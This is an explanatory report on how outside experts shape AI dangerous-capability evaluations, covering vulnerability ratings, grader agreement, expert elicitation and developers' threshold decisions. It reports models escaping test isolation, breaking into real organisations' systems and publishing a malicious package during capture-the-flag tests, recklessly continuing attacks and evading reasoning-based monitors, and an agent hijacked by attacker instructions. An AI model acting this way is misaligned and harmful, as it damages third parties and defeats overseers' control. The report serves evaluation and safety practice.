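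Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both the model and the software's maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who received five findings. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

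Maintainers may know that an attacker could never reach certain code, or that users should not expect the program to protect them in a given situation. They may also tend to play down flaws in their own work. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a service for ranking vulnerabilities and so has an interest in showing that automatic ratings are unreliable. The gap is still too large to ignore. An outside specialist can usually confirm that a flaw exists, but rating its severity may require someone who knows how people use the software.

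Specialists cannot keep up with the number of findings. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 (about 17%). Anthropic (2026) reports that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were valid, although this counts flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this.

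An evaluator who needs results before a release will face the same shortage. If specialists checked a random sample of findings instead of starting with the most alarming ones, the evaluator would get a better estimate of how many are real. As with biology questions, the specialists should give their own rating before they see the model's.

### CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent

Security specialists also test whether an attacker could take control of an AI product. In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI's team had expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security.

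According to OpenAI, the two vulnerabilities the team found could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by also hijacking the agent (making it follow an attacker's instructions). The combined attack worked about half the time. The team's mix of security and AI skills mattered because a conventional security team might have found the two flaws but dismissed them as minor, while AI specialists working alone might never have found them.

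CAISI reported the attacks immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI then tested the fix. It describes a more thorough process for its work with AISI that summer. A team with expertise in AI red teaming and biosecurity tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two sides met about once a week. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. The work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining the software that monitors conversations.

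### Tests that reached real organisations

Before starting a test, penetration testers agree with the client on which systems they may attack. AI models need the same limits, but in several 2026 evaluations they didn't have them.

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped from an isolated test and reached Hugging Face. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests in an environment that Irregular provided. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. It did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither company noticed.

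In one test, the simulated target had the same name as a real company with a website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so it was available. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

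Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. The same partner built all four tests. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone watching the network to intervene.

Most of these failures involved checks familiar to experienced penetration testers. Someone should have compared the invented company's name with those of real companies, confirmed that the model could reach its intended target, and tried to connect to the internet from inside the test. The instructions should have listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, but they only made a false claim about the network.

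Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' behaviour, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. But it later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself carried on in most of the reruns. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a model to notice a mistake in the test and stop.

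### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and by 31 August had resumed them with new safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what it now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- Run the test without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
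- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access.
- Monitor the run as it happens, and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

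These requirements would apply to Irregular if it continued this work. Irregular also began its own investigation in July. Anthropic follows the same practices internally. It has moved high-risk tests to more isolated environments and added software that blocks a suspected escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

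Isolation would not prevent every incident of this kind. In the OpenAI case, the models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw, which is why Anthropic wants evaluators to test the barrier itself. AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Tests with internet access can be more realistic, but they depend entirely on clear limits and someone ready to stop the run.

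A stop rule should respond to what the model does on the network, regardless of how the model explains it. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But some monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's explanation that everything was simulated.

The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular also shows that it is risky for two organisations to share these checks without making one person responsible. A named security specialist should approve the permitted targets, the network isolation and the stop rules before the first run, and should have the authority to end the test even if the developer needs the result for a release.

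## How are experts' judgments scored and combined?

Two specialists who read the same laboratory protocol often disagree about whether it would work. Evaluators therefore have to measure how much their graders agree and choose a rule for combining their judgments, and that choice can determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

### A grading exercise

Suppose an evaluator has 100 written answers to questions about failed experiments, some from a model and some from people, and three biologists to grade them.

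The evaluator starts by writing the rubric. If the only criterion were that an answer be "good", each biologist would apply their own standard, so the rubric needs narrower criteria, such as whether the answer identifies why the experiment failed and whether the proposed fix would work. The rubric also has to cover answers that are mostly correct. An answer with nine correct steps and one mistake that would ruin the experiment could score 90% or zero. Zero is the better score if the threat model concerns beginners, who would probably miss the mistake, but 90% may be fairer if it concerns trained scientists, who could correct it.

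The biologists then practise by grading the same ten answers and comparing their grades. If the grades differ, the evaluator makes the rubric clearer. These ten answers don't count towards the final score.

Biologists who grade the answers shouldn't know which ones came from the model, because someone who expects models to invent things will look harder for errors in the model's answers. Writing style can also reveal the model, so removing names isn't enough. When Gupta and colleagues tested a model's effect on weapons planning, all participants filled in the same form in the first person, and staff deleted remarks that mentioned the model. Shuffling the answers also helps, because a mediocre answer looks better after a terrible one.

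At least two biologists grade each answer without discussing it. The evaluator should keep these original grades even if the biologists later talk and change their minds, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the rubric was clear.

The evaluator also needs a rule for disagreements. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, and that letting one person decide gives that person too much influence. A discussion can bring out the reasons for each grade, but the most confident person may win. If a narrow specialism has only two qualified graders and they disagree, recording the answer as disputed may be better than letting someone from a neighbouring field decide.

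### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same grade. This can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

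Suppose two graders mark each of 100 answers as dangerous or harmless, and they agree on 80. If each marks 50 answers as dangerous, the probability that both mark a given answer as dangerous by chance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the probability that both mark it as harmless is also 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

If each grader flags only 15 answers, chance agreement is much higher, at 74.5% (0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85), because both graders call most answers harmless. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

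| | Each grader flags 50 | Each grader flags 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 40 | 5 |
| Only one flags it | 20 | 20 |
| Neither flags it | 40 | 75 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

If two graders each flag 15 of 100 answers as dangerous but have only 5 of those in common, they agree on 80% of all answers but on only 5 of the 25 that at least one of them flagged. Reporting only "80% agreement" would hide this, even though the test is meant to find dangerous answers. In an extreme case, a grader who flagged nothing would agree on 85 answers with one who flagged 15, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero.

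Kappa can also fall when the graders are no less accurate. Suppose two graders each catch 90% of dangerous answers, wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of answers, whatever share is dangerous. But kappa is 0.64 if half the answers are dangerous and 0.25 if only 5% are. In the 5% case, about two-thirds of the answers each grader flags are harmless. Evaluators should therefore publish counts like those in the table alongside kappa, and be careful when comparing kappas from tests with very different shares of dangerous answers.

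On a scale from 0 to 10, the basic version of kappa treats grades of 7 and 8 as the same size of disagreement as grades of 0 and 10. Krippendorff's alpha can take the size of a disagreement into account and works with more than two graders. Evaluators also use Spearman correlation, which measures whether graders rank the answers in the same order. The correlation can be perfect even if one grader scores every answer three points lower than the other, so it may not reveal a difference that puts a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

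### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM is a standard for reporting the results of chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues, who include researchers at SecureBio and METR, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what a score could show, an example question |
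| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Questions, answer key, human or automated graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, methods used to bring out its full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | A human baseline, or the reason for not having one and another comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

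A report earns half a point on a criterion if it gives the minimum information and a full point if it gives the rest. The criteria on grading and baselines ask for the following:

| Subject | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number of graders and how the evaluator recruited them |
| Grading process | Instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer and the rule for disagreements |
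| Agreement | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa, or why none is suitable |
| Automated grader | The underlying model | Any changes to that model |
| Automated grading process | Instructions and how the grader judged answers | An example prompt, and whether and how the evaluator combined repeated grades |
| Check on the automated grader | Whether the evaluator compared it with experts or another automated grader | An agreement statistic and the share of answers checked, or why there was no check |
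| People in the human baseline | Number and qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them |
| Baseline results | Summary scores | Uncertainty, and the reason for choosing those scores |
| Baseline conditions | Time limit and permitted resources | Incentives and the time people actually spent |

If a developer has no human baseline, it must explain why and offer another comparison, such as the score of a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with other models could hide a steady rise in dangerous ability.

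The minimum standard for agreement is weak. A developer could call 80% raw agreement "high" and earn half a point, even if kappa was 0.22. A developer can also earn full credit without checking its automated grader if it briefly explains why it didn't. This is lenient, because McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise answers from related models and give them higher scores.

These gaps exist partly because STREAM judges how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could earn every point for a badly designed benchmark by describing it fully, though an outside biologist would then have enough information to find the faults. The necessary information must appear in the developer's own report, so a developer cannot rely on a human baseline that readers would have to look up in another paper. The developer can withhold hazardous details if it shares them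 with an independent party that vouches for them in the report.

### Grading attack plans

The Amazon study, published in July 2026, shows how difficult grading becomes when the answer is a whole attack plan. Gupta and colleagues count 527 participants with little relevant training, although their group sizes add up to 531. The participants worked in three groups:

- The crossover group (178 people) wrote plans with a search engine on the first day and revised them with a model on the second.
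- The control group (178 people) wrote plans with a search engine and did not return.
- The treatment group (175 people) wrote plans with the model from the start.

The researchers compared the treatment group's plans with the other two groups' first-day plans to test whether the model helped people plan from scratch. To test whether it helped people improve a plan, they compared the crossover group's plans before and after revision. Some of that improvement could have come from extra time, because the crossover group had another four-hour session as well as the model, and nobody revised a plan without the model.

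Each participant received a target, a budget and a profile of an imaginary attacker. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, a smuggler wanted to acquire material and take it across a border. Participants wrote down how they would carry out each stage but did not attempt any of it.

Two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan independently, without knowing whether a model had helped. Technical experts scored each stage for accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that its science would work. Operational experts estimated the chance that security forces would stop the attacker and the chance that the non-scientific parts would succeed. All four estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, the chance that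 it would cause mass casualties.

When grading individual stages, technical experts were told to assume that all the earlier ones had succeeded. Otherwise, a mistake in production would have lowered the grades for every later stage and hidden where the model had helped. The experts were also told not to penalise brief plans that covered the necessary steps, because a real attacker could spend months on the details.

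Another expert joined if two graders differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or by 30 percentage points on a probability. The new grade was averaged with the others rather than used to settle the disagreement. For example, if two experts gave 2 and 8 and a third gave 3, the result would be 4.3.

The 30-point trigger was also too coarse for estimates of mass casualties, where the study's thresholds were between 2% and 4%. One expert could estimate 0% and another 25% without prompting a third opinion. The paper reports no agreement statistic, so readers can't tell how often this happened. Applying STREAM's criterion on agreement would have revealed this omission, although the standard covers benchmarks, not studies of this kind.

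### Results in the four fields

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material uplift" if it was unlikely to be due to chance, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. Experts also rated the model's instruction, and the researchers compared the estimated chances of success with thresholds based on past attacks. The probabilities below come from whichever panel, technical or operational, gave the lower average.

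| Field | Material uplift | Instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery (threshold) | Chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological plans met all the study's criteria. But the rule required improvement in both comparisons, and the written results describe significant technical improvement only for radiological plans made from scratch, so it is unclear how the radiological plans met it.

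The chemical result shows why expert-level instruction isn't enough to demonstrate uplift. Experts rated the model highly as a teacher, but the science in the chemical plans did not measurably improve. Participants may have been able to find similar information with a search engine, or may have failed to use what the model told them.

Another test used keywords instead of experts to detect technical instruction. A conversation qualified if one of the model's replies contained a word from each of two lists, which included "steps" and "gram". The model passed easily in every field, but everyday instructions such as a cake recipe would also pass.

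The historical thresholds are based on few cases. Of 89 past biological plots, none caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten and set the threshold at 4%. With two fewer such cases, the threshold would have been about 2%, below the model's 2.6%. The method also sets lower thresholds for types of attack that have usually failed. For example, a plan with a 20% chance of delivering a weapon would exceed the threshold for radiological attacks but not for chemical ones.

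All these probabilities are experts' predictions about plans that nobody can ethically carry out. The grading was also expensive, because each plan needed four to six experts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could grade plans first, with experts checking afterward, but only after careful comparison with fully human grading.

### Delphi and IDEA

Experts can grade a protocol against a rubric, but evaluators need a different method when experts estimate the chance that a criminal group will succeed with a model's help, because nobody can write an answer key for that. If evaluators put the experts in a room and ask for one number, the most senior or talkative person has too much influence.

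In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This may continue for several rounds, often with the aim of reaching a consensus. The IDEA protocol is a modified version whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It doesn't require consensus:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
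2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss why they differ.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates with a formula.

Asking experts how confident they are in their ranges makes the ranges comparable. If two experts both give a range of 10% to 30%, but one is 60% confident in it and the other is 90% confident, the organiser has to widen the first expert's range before combining the two.

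The discussion is meant to let experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* kept scores anonymous in both rounds to reduce peer pressure, and sought agreement only on the meaning of terms. Other researchers have used IDEA for conservation in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* and for military technology in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*.

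### Turning cyber benchmarks into risk estimates

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, has used IDEA to estimate what a benchmark score means for the risk of an attack. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security specialists about a criminal group trying to create malware to attack a large company. The specialists started from professional forecasters' estimate that the group had a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI.

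The specialists then looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest of the five and 330 minutes for the hardest. For each task, the specialists estimated the group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its model could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to read, estimate, discuss and revise.

Their estimates suggested that models available at the time raised the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide mainly because the specialists worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that a model with these skills would greatly help criminals who had little technical ability. The other thought that performance on isolated exercises was a poor guide to how much a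 model would help with the messy work of creating malware, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

Murray and colleagues also published the individual estimates, which show how much discussion can change an estimate. For the easiest task, one specialist's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the other two in the group had given 25% and 25.5%. The numbers don't show whether the specialist corrected a misunderstanding or gave in to the group.

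Of the 20 people invited to the panel, 11 accepted and only seven gave estimates for every task. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. This was reasonable, but with so few people it could noticeably change the result. Some specialists also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because they saw the tasks in order of difficulty.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the method to whole attacks. They calculated expected yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. Nine of the 43 security specialists they approached agreed to take part. Each estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, which required 50 sets of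 estimates per round. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, led the discussion between the two rounds.

The researchers weighted all nine specialists equally and kept each person's estimates together. Their simulation repeatedly picked one specialist at random and calculated the damage using only that person's figures. This can produce a very different result from averaging the experts' estimates for each factor first. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance of success while another gives each 10%. Averaging by step gives 50% for each, so the attack has a 25% chance of success. Keeping the experts separate gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%, and also preserves their disagreement.

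The specialists differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. In the combined result, the average increase in damage was higher than the middle half of simulated outcomes because a few very large estimates pulled it up. One specialist's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, possibly because the specialist had overlooked that figure.

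Human specialists estimated only the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model play five different experts to cover all nine scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probability estimates were close to the specialists', but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their method is still useful for identifying assumptions that experts disagree about, such as the one about capture-the-flag exercises in the pilot.

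### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Equal weighting gives careful and careless estimators the same influence. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke and colleagues developed the Classical Model, which instead weights experts by how well they do on "seed" questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the organiser knows the answers to these questions but the experts do not, and that the method scores experts on calibration and informativeness.

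Calibration measures whether an expert's stated uncertainty is accurate. For each question, the expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

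An expert whose answers fell 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the four ranges would get a calibration score of about 0.62, while an overconfident expert whose answers fell 5, 5, 5 and 5 would get about 0.00014. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't get a high weight by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

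Calibration usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because experts' calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, an optimised version of the method put almost all the weight on one or two people. A developer that consulted eight virologists could therefore publish a result based mostly on one virologist's opinion.

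Cooke's method has performed well in other fields. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that across 33 applications its combined estimates were more accurate and more informative overall than those from equal weighting. In an earlier comparison described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), the method beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. That result is less convincing than it looks because, as the paper points out, the researchers measured success on the same questions they used to set the weights.

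The number of seed questions is another problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites a warning that ten may be too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities would also struggle to find relevant questions. Unpublished laboratory results could test a biologist's judgement about experiments, and confidential records of past intrusions could test a security specialist's. But someone who predicts experiments well may be poor at predicting what a terrorist would do, and there have been too few biological attacks to test those predictions.

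### How the combining rule can decide the result

Suppose five experts rate how much a model would help an attacker on a scale from 1 to 5, and the developer requires extra safeguards if the combined rating is 3 or more. The experts give ratings of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. The model needs no extra safeguards if the developer uses the mean or the median, which are both 2, but it does if the developer uses the maximum, which is 4.

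Using the highest rating makes sense if one expert may have noticed something the others missed, such as a way round a step they considered impossible. But it also means that the more experts a developer consults, the more likely it is to fail a safe model. If each expert independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving a safe model a high rating, at least one of five will do so 23% of the time, and at least one of 20 will do so 64% of the time. This gives a developer that wants to avoid false alarms a reason to ask fewer experts.

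The mean and the median can also give opposite results, especially with small probabilities. If three experts estimate the chance of mass casualties at 1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 1% but the mean is 7.3%. With a threshold of 4%, the model would pass by the median and fail by the mean.

In the Amazon study, for example, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from biological plans made with the model at 2.6%, while operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which was below the 4% threshold. The average of the two panels, about 11%, would have exceeded it. The overall result for biology would not have changed, because the model fell short on material uplift and both panels' estimates of weapon delivery were below the threshold.

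Using the lower figure makes sense if each panel judged only its own side of the plan, since an attack needs both the science and the operation to succeed. But both panels had instructions to judge the whole plan, so averaging their figures would also have been defensible. Using the lower figure means that the less worried panel always determines the result, which is odd for a safety test.

Evaluators face a similar choice when they run a benchmark several times. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. They reason that the mean describes a model's typical behaviour, and that the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could be enough to cause harm.

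As with disputed questions, a developer should choose its rule for combining ratings before it sees any results. It should also publish the individual ratings where that is safe. It could use the median for the main result but require another specialist to check the reasons for any single rating at or above the threshold. In the example with five experts, the specialist would ask the fifth why they gave a 4. If that expert had found a real way round a difficult step, the developer should add the safeguards even though the median was 2.

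## How do expert findings change decisions?

Expert findings can affect what evaluators test next and what the developer does with the model. If a virologist reports that a model gave good advice on a difficult step, evaluators may write a test for that step, and the developer may add safeguards without waiting for the result.

Changes to tests are easier to document. OpenAI's safety reports from the summer of 2025 include an example of each main type:

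- Adding a test. On the advice of outside reviewers, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports, the company added a test of whether a model can find mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols.
- Redesigning a test. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) switched to a harder version of a virology test because SecureBio recommended it. The human baseline was 40% on the old version and 22.1% on the new one.
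- Repeating a test. OpenAI's o3 model first scored 43% on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols, just above the median expert's 42%. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the score dropped after the company did more to stop the model from finding answers online, and o3 no longer beat the median expert.
- Dropping a test. OpenAI stopped reporting results on high-school-level hacking exercises because they had become too easy to reveal anything about risk.

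The developer also has to decide what to do with the model itself, and can continue as planned, add safeguards, restrict access or hold it back. Experts only advise on this decision, so it is harder to tell what difference they made.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A result can give good reason to believe that a model is below a threshold, which rules the capability out, or that it has reached the threshold, which rules the capability in. Many results do neither. Suppose the threshold is that half of novices can complete a laboratory task with the model's help, and 40 novices try. If two succeed, the true rate is probably below 17%, which rules the capability out. If 35 succeed, it is probably above 74%, which rules the capability in. But if 18 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 60%, so the developer can't tell whether the model has reached the threshold.

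A developer should decide in advance what it will do if a result is unclear. Otherwise, with a release date approaching, it may treat a failure to show danger as evidence that the model is safe.

One of OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent is a fairly good example of ruling something out. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes on biological weapons, one with the agent and one with only search engines and similar resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

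OpenAI tested whether the agent's benefit was greater than 0.6 standard deviations, which it considered a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. If the true benefit had been 0.6, results this low would have occurred only about 5% and 1% of the time. The study therefore gives reasonable grounds for ruling out a large benefit on written questions, but not a moderate one. The participants also used the agent with its safeguards on, so their scores are weak evidence of what it could do without them.

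Developers should also choose their thresholds before testing, because the choice of baseline can change the result. METR (2025) counted o3 as above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. If OpenAI had set the baseline for the tacit-knowledge test at the experts' consensus instead of their 80th percentile, the count would have been two.

METR would ideally like developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. It recognises that this is difficult when developers add new tests, so it suggests, as a compromise, that they share any changes with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them.

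OpenAI's safety framework treats test scores as indicative and leaves the final decision to "holistic judgment". This is reasonable because a test may turn out to be faulty, as ProtocolQA did, and a rigid rule would force the developer to act on a wrong score. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer is using its judgment or moving the threshold to get the answer it wants. A developer could keep the flexibility by setting the threshold in advance and explaining any departure from it in writing.

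### Expert probing of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, which benchmarks don't measure directly, so the company also consulted a panel of specialists for both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The specialists used a helpful-only model to try biological scenarios of their own from start to finish, and rated how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model gave detailed help with particular steps or only summaries.

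The seven specialists who tested ChatGPT agent spent 21 to 35 hours on it in total. They rated it roughly equal to a specialist at answering questions, finding protocols and troubleshooting. It did worse on tasks that required operating software or carrying out a series of actions, possibly because of technical glitches and incomplete answers. An update could fix such glitches within weeks, so this weakness is a poor reason to rule out a capability.

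The panel doubted that an undergraduate could manage without laboratory skills, but it saw the real threat as a resourceful, persistent novice. This is more worrying than the ratings for a typical undergraduate would suggest, because someone planning an attack is likely to be more persistent than one.

Two other groups of specialists tested the agent. Experts from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether it could help create new biological threats. They rated none of the conversations as "Critical", the level above High. They found that the agent could summarise published work well but gave no significant help in designing feasible new threats beyond what existing resources offered. Eight people from SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining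 many sources. They thought this gave it some new abilities particularly useful to a malicious actor.

OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, reasoning that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold. It described the panel's ratings as part of the overall assessment but didn't give them a fixed weight. The decision was consistent with the experts' findings, but OpenAI might have made it from the benchmarks alone.

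Experts had a clearer influence on the safeguards. While helping to develop the threat model, they identified a danger that the agent could help people who were already experts, which the threshold for novices did not cover. OpenAI took measures against this before launch. An expert finding can therefore change a release without changing the model's classification.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, recommended the High classification and later found the safeguards sufficient. It based this finding on an internal report, which the system card summarizes. Outside experts had checked the threat model, but OpenAI does not say whether it showed the seven panel members its final reasoning. They may therefore have had no chance to correct any misreading of their ratings.

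The published result for the panel is also an average, which can hide disagreement. If each of the seven experts had given one overall rating, five 8s and two 7s would average 7.7, and so would five 9s, an 8 and a 1. In the second case, a reader would want to know what the expert who gave the 1 had seen.

OpenAI also classified GPT-5 as High, but said it did so mainly to prepare the organisation for later, more capable versions. It said GPT-5 itself was still on the cusp of the threshold. SecureBio had found the helpful-only version broadly similar to o3. Since OpenAI's main reason concerned future models, the experts' findings about GPT-5 probably had little effect on the classification.

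### The outside review of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or add safeguards to them, so it needed to know what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company retrained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag exercises.

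OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review this method. The reviewers received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and tests, and had a one-hour question session with the authors. METR also read transcripts from an earlier trial on a different model. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

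The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and published its own count of how OpenAI responded to them.

| Subject of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
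| Other information | 3 | 1 |

The low figure for additional tests may be partly due to the work involved, since a new biology test needs questions, reviewers and a human baseline. OpenAI built one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used in their own laboratories, with three questions about realistic mistakes in each. Twelve other scientists with PhDs provided the baseline, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only twelve people, that figure depends heavily on the third- and fourth-best scores, so a different group could easily have produced a different threshold. OpenAI used the test again for GPT-5.5 in 2026.

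The reviewers had concentrated on the right subject, because OpenAI's conclusion relied heavily on the model's weakness at correcting protocols. The retrained gpt-oss beat the average human score on virology questions and the 80th percentile of experts on tacit knowledge, but it scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below the threshold on TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI also noted that the model could not interpret images, which limits its use in a laboratory. If the protocol tests had been faulty, OpenAI would have had little else in its biology results to rule the capability out.

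METR's main remaining objection concerned the threshold for classifying a model as High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it considered test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence together. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them, so METR could not check whether OpenAI had followed good practice.

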